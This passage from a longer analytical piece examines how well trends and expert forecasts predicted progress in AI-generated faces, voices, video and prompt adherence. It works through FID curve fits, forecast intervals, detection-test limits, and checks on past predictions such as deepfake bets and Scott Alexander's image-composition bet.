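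Defeats for the developers would be more likely to raise the price of data than to end progress. The *Abra* models needed only 100 million distinct pictures, which a large commercial photo library could supply. Companies with such libraries, or the money to license them, would gain an advantage over open projects. Progress would probably slow more for rare subjects than for portraits, since a licensed library may contain few examples of rare subjects.

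Generated pictures are a poor replacement for photographs in training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2023) found that when successive generators were trained on the output of earlier ones, their pictures lost quality or variety unless each round included enough fresh photographs. The web now contains many more generated images than it did when LAION-5B appeared, so new collections need more careful filtering. The extra filtering is a reason to expect higher costs, but not a collapse, because developers can keep using older photographs.

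Cost is the clearest limit on a trend driven by computing. Stability AI's chief executive said that training the first Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 at market price. If Liang and colleagues' curve applied to it, halving its FID through computing alone would cost about $12 million at the same prices, and halving it again about $220 million. Cheaper chips would reduce these sums, but they would be higher if FID has a minimum it can't fall below. The largest technology companies could pay for both steps, but a university group could not.

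Developers of large models pay to find good training settings as well as for the final training run. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the cost of finding these settings as an obstacle to scaling. Its method finds them on small networks and transfers them to large ones. Chickering and colleagues used a related technique, checking the learning rate on networks of up to 250 million parameters and then using it unchanged at 2 billion.

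Companies also have to pay to generate every picture their users request, which favours small networks trained on more data. Chickering and colleagues found that, with total computing held fixed, doubling the number of tokens per parameter from the most efficient ratio raised the loss by less than 0.5%. The doubling meant training a network about 30% smaller on about 40% more data. A company can make its generator cheaper to run with almost no drop in quality, but it will use up its supply of training images sooner.

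## Fitting the trend and extending it

For portraits, one series of scores is consistent enough to fit a trend to. The same group at Nvidia computed FID for all four generators in the series, using the FFHQ portraits at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

The four scores come from three papers by Karras and colleagues. They introduced FFHQ in the StyleGAN paper (2018), so the Progressive GAN paper (2017) has no score on it. As a baseline, they trained a Progressive GAN on FFHQ and got 8.04, against 4.40 for StyleGAN. The StyleGAN2 paper repeats the 4.40 and gives 2.84 for StyleGAN2. The StyleGAN3 paper reports 2.79 for one version of the generator and 3.07 for another that also handles rotation.

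Taking all the scores from one research group avoids large errors. When Stein and colleagues remeasured published generators on FFHQ at 256 × 256, StyleGAN-XL's score rose only from 2.19 to 2.26, but latent diffusion's rose from 4.98 to 8.11.

An exponential becomes a straight line when plotted as logarithms, so two points are enough to fit one. Using Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2:

1. Take the natural logarithms of 8.04 and 2.84, which are 2.084 and 1.044.
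2. Divide the difference by the 26 months between the papers, which gives a fall of 0.0400 a month.
3. Divide ln 2, or 0.693, by 0.0400. FID halves about every 17 months.

With $t$ in months since October 2017, the curve is

$$\text{FID}(t) = 8.04\,e^{-0.0400\,t}$$

The table compares it with the published scores, including one from a later generator, StyleGAN-XL.

| Date | Generator | Published FID | FID on the curve |
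|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | Progressive GAN | 8.04 | 8.04 (fitted) |
| Dec 2018 | StyleGAN | 4.40 | 4.59 |
| Dec 2019 | StyleGAN2 | 2.84 | 2.84 (fitted) |
| June 2021 | StyleGAN3 | 2.79 | 1.38 |
| Feb 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | 2.02 | 1.00 |

The curve passes within 5% of StyleGAN's score, which wasn't used in the fit. But that score falls in the middle of the data, so it doesn't test how well the curve extrapolates. The last two rows are a holdout test of that, and in both the published FID is twice the predicted one.

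### Why the forecast missed

StyleGAN3 was designed to improve motion, not to lower FID. In the paper's own tests, a lightly modified StyleGAN2 scored 2.70, slightly better than StyleGAN3. StyleGAN3 also had a smaller network, with 22.3 million parameters against StyleGAN2's 30.0 million. A larger network would probably have scored lower. In a test on 256 × 256 faces, doubling the number of feature maps cut FID from 4.62 to 3.80, though training took almost four times as long. That is a drop of 18%, while staying on the curve required FID to halve.

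The best score from any group is a fairer test of the trend than the next paper from one group. *StyleGAN-XL* (2022) claimed the record on FFHQ with an FID of 2.02, 26 months after StyleGAN2. Over those months, FID fell at a rate that would halve it about every 53 months, a third of the earlier rate.

The 2.02 may also be flattering. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator looks at images through networks that had already learned from ImageNet, and so did the Inception network that computes FID. A generator trained this way may learn to match the features that Inception measures without looking equally improved to people. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) therefore lists StyleGAN-XL separately, among models that leak ImageNet features. Its own GAN, which has no such leak, scored 2.75 on FFHQ at 256 × 256, where StyleGAN2 had scored 3.78. That is a fall of 27% in five years. (StyleGAN-XL's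 developers did guard against the problem on ImageNet by recomputing the distance with an untrained Inception network. Their generator still beat its rivals, but they didn't report the same check for faces.)

Some of the earlier gains also came from changes that developers could make only once. The StyleGAN researchers first improved their Progressive GAN baseline with longer training, tuned settings, a different loss and smoother resizing. These changes took FID from 8.04 to 5.25, about 70% of the total fall to 4.40 on a logarithmic scale, and the new style-based design supplied the rest. In StyleGAN2, dropping progressive growing, which can't be repeated, and redesigning both networks took FID from 4.34 to 3.31. Larger networks then took it to 2.84, and developers can enlarge them again if they pay for it.

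FID may have stopped reflecting some of the progress. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports that its diffusion model did not match StyleGAN-XL's FID on FFHQ at 1024 × 1024, but set a record on distances computed with DINOv2 features, which agree better with human judgment. A forecaster who followed only FID would have seen no new record in this comparison for two years.

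### How wide the interval should have been

A forecast of 1.38 with no range around it is hard to judge. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the range should be for technologies whose costs fall roughly exponentially. They treat the logarithm of the cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average change per year, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Because each year starts from wherever the last one ended, a bad year permanently shifts the path. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is the latest value plus $\tau$ times the estimated drift. If the estimate rests on $m$ past steps, the variance of the forecast error is

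$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast multiplies by $\tau$. More past data shrinks only the second term.

In this model, the best estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last observations, because the ones in between cancel out. Drawing the FFHQ curve through Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2 was therefore correct, and StyleGAN's score matters only for estimating $K$.

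The logarithm of FID fell at a yearly rate of 0.517 over the first step, which took 14 months, and 0.438 over the second, which took 12. With only two steps, the estimate of $K$ is the difference between these rates divided by √2, or 0.056. StyleGAN3 came 1.5 years after the last fitted point, so the bracket in the formula is 1.5 + 2.25/2 = 2.625, and the standard error is 0.056 × √2.625 = 0.090. A normal distribution then gives a 95% interval for FID of 1.16 to 1.65, far below the actual 2.79.

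That interval is much too narrow because it was calculated as if $K$ were known, when $K$ was estimated from two steps that can be similar by chance. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the bell curve with a Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails when data are scarce. With one degree of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 0.44 to 4.4. At the top of that range, the new generator would be no better than StyleGAN was in 2018.

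The next table shows how the number of past steps affects the width of the 95% interval. Each entry is the distance from the central forecast to the edge of the interval, on the logarithmic scale, as a multiple of the estimated $K$.

| Past steps | 1.5 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

One more step would have cut the width by more than two-thirds, while going from 10 steps to 20 hardly helps at short range. The expected squared error isn't finite with three steps or fewer, so Farmer and Lafond give a formula for it only when $m$ is greater than 3.

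A forecaster with a short series can also use a value of $K$ estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond estimated it for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and found that fast-improving ones were also less predictable. Their fitted line gives $K$ = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement rate. At the FFHQ rate of 0.48, $K$ is about 0.385, seven times the value estimated from the series itself. With this value and a normal distribution, the 95% interval is 0.41 to 4.7, and StyleGAN3 lies about 1.1 standard errors above the central forecast, which is an unremarkable miss.

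The borrowed figure is a rough guide, since it describes dollar costs and FID isn't a cost. It may also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on the previous five steps and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. At long horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They had already removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because those showed no statistically significant improvement. People who forecast from a row of generated faces have made a similar selection, since nobody would have assembled the row if the faces hadn't improved.

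### Why the rise doesn't reveal the ceiling

The random walk has no limit built into it. Many real processes do, and they often follow a logistic curve, the standard S-shape:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + \left(\dfrac{L}{y_0} - 1\right)e^{-rt}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $y_0$ the starting value and $r$ the early growth rate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), which uses the curve for population growth, notes that the curve is close to an exponential while the value is far below the ceiling. So a forecaster who sees only the early part can't tell how high the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

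Take a quality score that starts at 1 and initially doubles every year:

| Curve | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no ceiling | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 64.0 | 1,024 |
| Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7.99 | 63.6 | 929 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 7.94 | 60.2 | 506 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1.98 | 3.88 | 7.48 | 39.3 | 91 |

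After three years, the highest and lowest curves differ by less than 7%. Ordinary variation in measurement could hide most of that gap, since StyleGAN2's two published scores, 2.84 and 2.70, differ by 5%. By year 10, the exponential is eleven times as high as the lowest curve.

The FFHQ series has the same problem, except that FID falls towards a floor instead of rising towards a ceiling. An exponential that levels off at a floor has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through the first three scores, which puts the floor at about 1.1. Changing StyleGAN2's score from 2.84 to 2.70 lowers the floor to about 0.4. Neither version would have made the forecast accurate, since they predict 1.8 and 1.4 for June 2021.

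Fitting a logistic curve always produces a ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that when the early data carry no information about that ceiling, the fitted value gives only "spurious certainty". Its example is a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If everyone else behaves differently, sales to enthusiasts can't be used to predict how many people will eventually buy it.

The fitted ceiling also tends to be too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. When COVID-19 appeared, many people fitted S-curves to the running total of infections. The American total from March to July 2020 followed two S-curves in succession, so a curve fitted to the first would have levelled off too soon.

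Progress in generated images also came in steps like these, one from GANs and another from diffusion models. A forecaster who fitted a ceiling to GAN results would have estimated the limit of only one method on one kind of picture.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes a related argument about software tasks. It uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how long a task can be (in human working time) before a model fails half the time. METR had fitted an exponential that doubled about every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the same 15 AI models and found that its turning point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed in June 2025. Their second model multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, and puts the turning point for reasoning in June 2026.

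Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this isn't evidence that it describes the trend better. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of task length, which gives a twofold miss the same weight on a short task as on a long one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the length itself and then scored both curves by that measure, which favours their own. They acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable, and conclude that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". Their data end in November 2025, and METR has measured longer horizons since.

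They also prove that the product of several S-curves with staggered turning points can keep growing rapidly until the last curve flattens. If progress works this way, steady growth depends on a supply of new methods, and past growth doesn't guarantee that more will arrive.

A forecaster can sometimes measure the limit of a metric instead of fitting it. For FID, the forecaster can estimate the lowest realistic score by randomly splitting a large set of real portraits in half and computing the distance between the halves, correcting for their size. For speech ratings, the limit is the score of a human recording, and for detection tests it is the accuracy expected from guessing. These limits don't show whether or when generators will reach them.

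### When viewers are already guessing

A detection test loses resolution well before accuracy reaches 50%. Suppose viewers' sensitivity, d′, halves with each new generator, which is steady exponential progress. The third column of this table gives the number of independent judgements needed for the 95% margin of error to be as small as the distance between accuracy and 50%.

| d′ | Accuracy, single images | Judgements needed |
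|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 69% | 26 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 99 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 390 |
| 0.125 | 52.5% | 1,550 |

The generators improve by the same proportion each time, but accuracy falls by 9 points, then 5, then 2.5, so a plot of accuracy against time would make progress appear to be running out. Detecting each further halving also takes about four times as many judgements. Real studies need even more because judgements of the same few pictures aren't independent.

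Hyperrealism can push accuracy below 50%. A fall from 50% to 44% means that viewers have noticed a difference between generated faces and photographs but misread it, so forecasters should not count the fall as a further gain in realism. If the next generator removed that difference, accuracy would rise to 50% even though the faces had become more like photographs. The distance of d′ from zero, in either direction, is a better measure of how much viewers can still distinguish generated faces from photographs.

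### Getting past the ceiling

A harder test can make differences between generators visible again, as long as researchers introduce it before the old test stops distinguishing them. They should run both tests on one or two generators and use the overlap to join the series. Otherwise, the switch will look like a sudden loss of realism.

The most obvious change is to move the task from portraits to full figures, then to groups of people handling objects, with the prompts fixed in advance. Showing the pictures at full size also helps. Longer viewing gives people time to search for flaws such as a mismatched earring, and researchers can record how long each viewer needs to reach a given accuracy.

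Expert judges also raise the ceiling, but "expert" needs a definition, because someone with an exceptional memory for faces, a forensic examiner and a person who has just watched a training video about one generator have different skills. Pooling several viewers' answers has the same effect when their mistakes are independent.

The real photographs should resemble those used to train each generator in the series. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) tested faces from six generators, from Progressive GAN to StyleGAN3, against real ones from FFHQ. Testing so many generators in one study is a good basis for a trend, but its Progressive GAN was trained on celebrity photographs rather than FFHQ. Viewers might have spotted the oldest fakes partly because they looked like celebrity photographs, which would exaggerate the improvement since then.

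Of the remedies, counting failures over many samples leaves the most room to measure further progress. If a fraction $p$ of a generator's pictures contain an obvious fault, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ random pictures is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 5%, a set of 20 pictures has a 64% chance of containing a faulty one. At 1%, the chance falls to 18%, and a viewer would need about 100 pictures to bring it back to roughly 64%. This fivefold improvement would barely change accuracy on single pictures, since it can change the answer on only four pictures in a hundred.

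StyleGAN had this sort of failure in perhaps 0.1% of its images, where the usual droplet-like blob was missing and the picture was severely corrupted. A study with 100 random faces would have had about a 10% chance of including such an image.

Measuring a low failure rate takes a large sample. If a reviewer checks 300 random pictures and finds no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pictures without a fault. The pictures must also be unselected, because keeping the best of four attempts can remove most of the failures the test is meant to count.

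### Writing a forecast that someone can check

The forecast "Generated faces will soon be indistinguishable from photographs" is too vague to be clearly wrong. A checkable version would specify a measure, a judge, a task, a date and a probability. The table gives these for a forecast that someone could have made in December 2019, and for one about human viewers that someone could make in October 2026.

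| Part | FID forecast, made in 2019 | Viewer forecast, made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | FID of 2.0 or lower | d′ between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Judge | The standard Inception network, with 50,000 generated images against the FFHQ photographs | 500 untrained adults on full-size screens, with no time limit |
| Task | Portraits at 1024 × 1024, by any research group | 100 random portraits from one text-to-image generator and 100 new photographs of similar people in a similar style |
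| Date | Paper public by 30 June 2021 | Test finished by 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 72% | The forecaster's own, fixed before the test |

The 72% comes from the fitted curve and the borrowed $K$ of 0.385. Estimating $K$ from the series itself and using the Student t distribution would have given a probability of 92%. The event didn't happen. StyleGAN-XL claimed the record eight months after the deadline, with a score of 2.02.

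The forecaster can't calculate the probability for the viewer forecast in a similar way. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of five generators, the oldest was the hardest to detect, so there is no downward trend in d′ to extend. The forecaster has to judge how likely developers are to give up the polished look, and should write that reasoning beside the probability.

Small choices in a forecast's wording can decide whether it comes true. "Any research group" is easier to satisfy than "the next StyleGAN", and "the best generator" is easier than "the most popular". The forecast should also specify the prompts and the generator's version, with no hand-picking allowed. If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the forecast should be void, because the lack of a study isn't evidence that people can still tell the difference.

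## Scoring forecasts already made

Past forecasts about generated media are hard to score because most did not say what would be measured, who would judge it or by what date. Some also confused quality with harm, but a forecaster can be right about what a generator will be able to produce and wrong about what people will do with it.

### The 2018 misuse report

Brundage and colleagues looked five years ahead, so their expectations fell due in February 2023. Three of them concern synthetic media:

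- They saw "no obvious reason" why imitated voices could not become "indistinguishable from genuine recordings", unless somebody designed special authentication measures.
- In one of their scenarios, highly realistic videos show state leaders making inflammatory comments that they never made.
- They thought that recording and authentication technology "still has an edge over forgery technology", but that good forgeries might end this and make it easier for people to deny true allegations.

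Their evidence included the row of GAN faces, voice-imitation software that companies were already selling, and deepfakes, the face-swapped videos that began spreading on Reddit in late 2017. They gave no probabilities and warned that some scenarios might not be technically possible within five years, so strictly speaking no outcome could have proved them wrong. The deadline was also loose, because the co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of "the next five to ten years" in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which would extend the deadline to 2028.

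The three expectations did fairly well as plain predictions. The video scenario came close to happening in March 2022, when a fake video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender. The Washington Times (2023) lists that video alongside one of President Putin announcing martial law. The Zelenskyy fake was crude, but Brookings (2023) judged a month before the deadline that nearly any actor in a conflict could generate realistic audio and video of the other side's leaders. That judgment is expert opinion and does not come from a detection test.

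Voices fell a little short. In January 2023, listeners in VALL-E's main test still preferred the real recordings.

The prediction about denials came true first. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) notes that people had already used claims of fakery to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. The paper appeared 17 months after the misuse report, when face swaps were still often easy to spot. A false denial can work without a good forgery, as long as the audience believes good forgeries exist.

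### Forecasts of harm

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a Yale law researcher and a co-author of the misuse report, bet a Manhattan cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. The video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018), which quotes a Wired story.

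Crootof appears to have lost the bet. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reports that the American midterms passed without a deepfake upset. In the video that caused the most trouble, somebody had used ordinary editing, which needs no AI, to speed up the journalist Jim Acosta's arm movements and change how an exchange looked. Some commentators then said they were confident that a deepfake would target and perhaps upend the 2020 election, but RAND notes that this didn't happen either.

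These forecasts could come true only if somebody made a convincing fake, released it during a campaign and got it to millions of people before a correction reached them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances were 90% that the technology was good enough, 50% that someone would use it this way, and 10% that the video would then spread far enough. The chance of all three is 4.5%. A forecaster could therefore be nearly certain about quality and still have good reason to predict that the harm wouldn't happen. Better generators would raise only the first figure, which was already high.

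Other harms did occur. Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* counted almost twice as many deepfake videos online as the 7,964 counted in December 2018, and a significant majority were pornographic. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* records that by July 2019 people were using face swaps to harass journalists and synthetic voices to commit financial crimes. The Carnegie Endowment later described the first publicly documented cases of deepfake fraud and extortion, but still rated the financial threat as low, and the experts it cited disagreed widely about how fast it would grow. In early 2024 news broke that an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong had sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat.

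Deepfakes appeared less often in politics than forecasters feared. A report that The Washington Times covered in September 2023 found only limited signs that states such as Russia and China were making significant use of them. The fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters came four months later and used audio rather than video.

### When would speech match a voice actor?

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. Forty-three of those who replied estimated when an AI system could read a text aloud and produce a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener".

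Respondents estimated when this would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Their median answer was nine years, or about mid-2025. They used their own judgement and didn't have to fit a trend.

Nine years is a combined figure from two forms of the question. Some researchers gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance of success within fixed periods. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the answers to the first form, along with those from a new survey in late 2019:

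| Years until the milestone | 2016 (24 researchers) | 2019 (20 researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, median answer | 5 | 1 |
| 50% chance, median answer | 10 | 3 |
| 50% chance, middle half of answers | 5 to 10.8 | 2 to 10 |
| 50% chance, lowest and highest answer | 3 and 50 | 0 and 10 |
| 90% chance, median answer | 16 | 10 |

The median date for a 50% chance moved from 2026 to 2022, even though researchers in 2019 had to answer the stricter question of when the milestone would be "achieved and made public", not just feasible. The most likely reason is that WaveNet appeared three months after the first survey closed and Tacotron 2 came a year later. However, the samples were small and consisted mostly of different people. In the other form of the question, 18 researchers in 2019 gave a median chance of 95% that the milestone would be reached within ten years.

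The 2019 median forecast was almost certainly too early. In late 2022, the best public systems could match one woman reading non-fiction, but not a range of voices or an expressive performance.

The 2016 median is harder to score because no study discussed here tested expert listeners on a fair comparison between generated speech and professional actors. Barrington and colleagues' untrained listeners labelled about 64% of short clips correctly in 2025, and experts should do at least as well, so the clones in that study would probably have failed. But those clones had to match particular people, while the survey question lets a laboratory choose whichever voice it generates best. A laboratory could probably have passed with a short, neutral passage by mid-2025, though success is much more doubtful with a page of dialogue that an actor would perform in several moods.

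In the same surveys, researchers' answers in 2016 implied that about 3.9 of the milestones would be reached by January 2022, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, and two were. That is a reasonable result overall, but some forecasts for individual milestones were far too early and others far too late. The 2016 group gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind published a system that reached the benchmark. A survey median for one milestone, such as speech, could be wrong by a decade even if the researchers do well on average.

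### "Perfectly real" in six to twelve months

Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who made well-known deepfakes, gave two forecasts in one week of September 2019. On Wednesday he told a conference at MIT that easy tools for making perfect deepfakes were two to three years away. On Friday he told CNBC that "perfectly real" ones were six to twelve months away. Futurism reports both statements, and the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Half A Year to a Year Away From ‘Perfectly Real’ Deepfakes* (2019) dates the CNBC interview to 20 September. The second forecast therefore fell due between March and September 2020.

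When CNBC asked why he had changed his estimate, Li said recent developments had led him to "recalibrate", according to Business Insider. He mentioned Zao, a Chinese app that put users' faces into film clips. But Zao had become popular about three weeks before the interview, well before his Wednesday estimate. An estimate that shrinks by two-thirds in two days without new evidence was probably very uncertain to begin with.

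Li's standard was also unclear. Futurism took "perfect" to mean virtually impossible to detect with the naked eye. HotHardware's *'Perfectly Real' Deepfake Videos Could Be Just 6 Months Away* quotes him making a much stronger claim, that there would soon be "no way that we can actually detect" deepfakes. He repeated the forecast to WBUR (2019) in October and added detection by "the best possible algorithm" to the standard.

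Li's forecast failed if the standard is whether algorithms could still detect fakes. Facebook ran a public contest for detection software and announced the results in June 2020, within the period Li's forecast covered. The winning program correctly classified about 65% of videos it had not seen before. That accuracy is poor for a product, but it means the fakes still contained clues that software could find.

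The result is less clear by the naked-eye standard. Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people's average accuracy on video was 57%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 67%, so ordinary viewers may do no better than guessing. This suggests that many people were already easy to fool, which is a weaker claim than Li's. The figure pools deepfakes of different ages and kinds, so it doesn't show that the best fakes of 2020 looked perfectly real.

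Face swaps are also the easier problem, because they change only the face in real footage, while a text-to-video generator has to produce the whole scene. *Video Reality Test* (2025) tested whether human experts and AI models could recognise generated videos, using clips made for their soothing close-up sounds, such as tapping and slicing. Human experts judged about 81% correctly, while the best general AI model judged 56% correctly on clips from Google's Veo 3.1, the most convincing generator in the test. Six years after Li's interview, people who knew what to look for could still recognise many generated videos, at least of this kind.

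### Alexander's bet on complex prompts

The most carefully specified of these forecasts is about prompt adherence. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained that DALL·E 2 could not combine the parts of a scene in the right relations, a skill researchers call compositionality. If he asked for a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder, he might get a creature half woman and half raven.

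Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research", because he thought a slightly better language model would solve most of them. A commenter called Vitor replied that the fault was fundamental to how these systems worked, and that fixing it properly was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence.

They bet $100, though Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later judged the images, gives the stake as $3,000. On 1 June 2025, the best generator available would make ten images for each of these prompts, as Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, lists them:

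1. A woman in a library, in stained glass. On her shoulder is a raven that holds a key in its mouth.
2. A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, as an oil painting.
3. A child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, as digital art.
4. An astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, as a 3D render.
5. A farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art.

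A prompt passed if at least one of its ten images was correct in every detail. Alexander needed three of the five prompts to pass, and Gwern, a writer on AI, would settle disputes.

Three months later he announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. He gave Google's Imagen three passes, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. He gave Parti, also from Google, two passes, because its first correct image for a third prompt was its eleventh, one over the limit. He gave Stable Diffusion none. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so he thought the technology had probably been good enough before he made the bet.

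Readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right. Imagen did not generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced every human, including the farmer, with a robot. Surge AI had its professional labellers check the images, and they approved only the picture of the cat. The object on the llama's tail looked more like a globe than a bell, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

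The scores over the three years were as follows. The two rows for December 2024 probably describe the same images.

| Date | Generator | Who scored it | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| Sept 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| Sept 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| Dec 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
| Dec 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
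| June 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | Alexander | 5 |

The January 2024 check settled a forecasting contest question about whether any generator would win the bet by the end of 2023. Users of prediction markets had given this a 62% chance, and it didn't happen. The Brier score, the usual penalty for a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Here it is 0.62², or 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. One question isn't enough to show that the market was badly calibrated, though. DALL·E 3 was only one prompt short of winning, and some users blamed the judge.

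In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong user judged that Imagen 3 passed every prompt except the raven one, using only four images per prompt. Scott Alexander was stricter and also failed the fox prompt because the lipstick was missing. The bet could therefore probably have been won by the end of 2024, depending on the judge.

On the settlement date, ChatGPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

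Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was wrong. He had expected the problem to go away within a few months, and it took two and a half to three years. Vitor's objection was even less accurate, unless ChatGPT-4o counts as human-level intelligence. A 2022 forecast between the two, of slow but ordinary progress, would have been more accurate than either.

The threshold was also lower than it looks. If a generator gets each prompt right in just one image out of ten, the chance that at least one of ten images is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Its chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is then about 77%, so it would probably win the bet. In the January 2024 results, the cat and the farmer each counted as one pass, although Surge AI found that DALL·E 3 had drawn the cat correctly in nine images out of ten and the farmer in only two.

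The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had met the specific terms but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander himself supplied a counterexample. He asked ChatGPT-4o for a fox that wore lipstick, held a red basketball under its arm and read a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key, and the generator couldn't get it quite right. He suspected something like a limit on working memory but said he couldn't prove it. Five short prompts can show that a generator has overcome a particular failure, but not how many parts it can handle before it fails again.

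### A holdout test from the end of 2024

The forecasts so far came from people with different methods. The holdout test here instead uses simple rules that leave little room for choice, because anyone who runs such a test afterwards already knows some of the answers.

The rule for realism is that once generators reach a level, they will stay there. Viewers had been at about chance on StyleGAN2 faces since 2022, so a forecaster would have predicted 45% to 55% accuracy on portraits from the leading generators of 2025. Guo and colleagues measured 78% on single portraits from ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5, well outside that range. Pavão's 54% for Midjourney v7 falls inside it, but he had picked the most convincing images. The forecast fails for ordinary output and succeeds for selected output, so the forecaster would have needed to specify which kind it covered.

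For prompt adherence, the scores that people gave in Kamath and colleagues' study allow a proper extrapolation. Percentages can't rise past 100, so it is better to extend the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On whole GenEval 2 prompts, the best generator in the study scored 2.5% in 2022 and 15.3% in 2024. Its odds rose from 0.026 to 0.181, or about 2.65 times a year. One more year at that rate gives odds of 0.48, which is a score of 32%. The same steps give the other two forecasts:

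| Score, as judged by people | Best, 2022 | Best, 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Best, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 42.5% | 77.0% | 88% | 93.1% |
| GenEval 2, parts correct | 33.7% | 67.8% | 81% | 84.4% |
| GenEval 2, whole prompts correct | 2.5% | 15.3% | 32% | 31.0% |

All three forecasts are within about 5 points, much closer than those from the curve for FFHQ portraits. Some of this accuracy is luck, because the rule uses only two years of data. Kamath and colleagues also collected these judgements in 2025, so nobody could have made this exact forecast in December 2024. The study's best generator of 2025 was a commercial model from Google, while its best generators for the earlier years were all models that anyone could download. If the study had included DALL·E 3 or Imagen 3, the earlier scores might have been higher and the growth slower.

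A forecaster could also have used Alexander's five prompts. Imagen 3 had passed three or four of them, so a perfect score by the end of 2025 was a natural prediction, and ChatGPT-4o achieved it by June. *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* reproduces the announcement in which OpenAI said the generator could follow complex prompts "with attention to detail", and on these five prompts the claim was fair.

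The evidence for 2026 is thinner. In April, Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car in pursuit. Earlier generators would probably have confused who was riding whom. The generator also added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Because this is a single picture selected for sharing, it shows what the generator can do at its best, not how often it succeeds.

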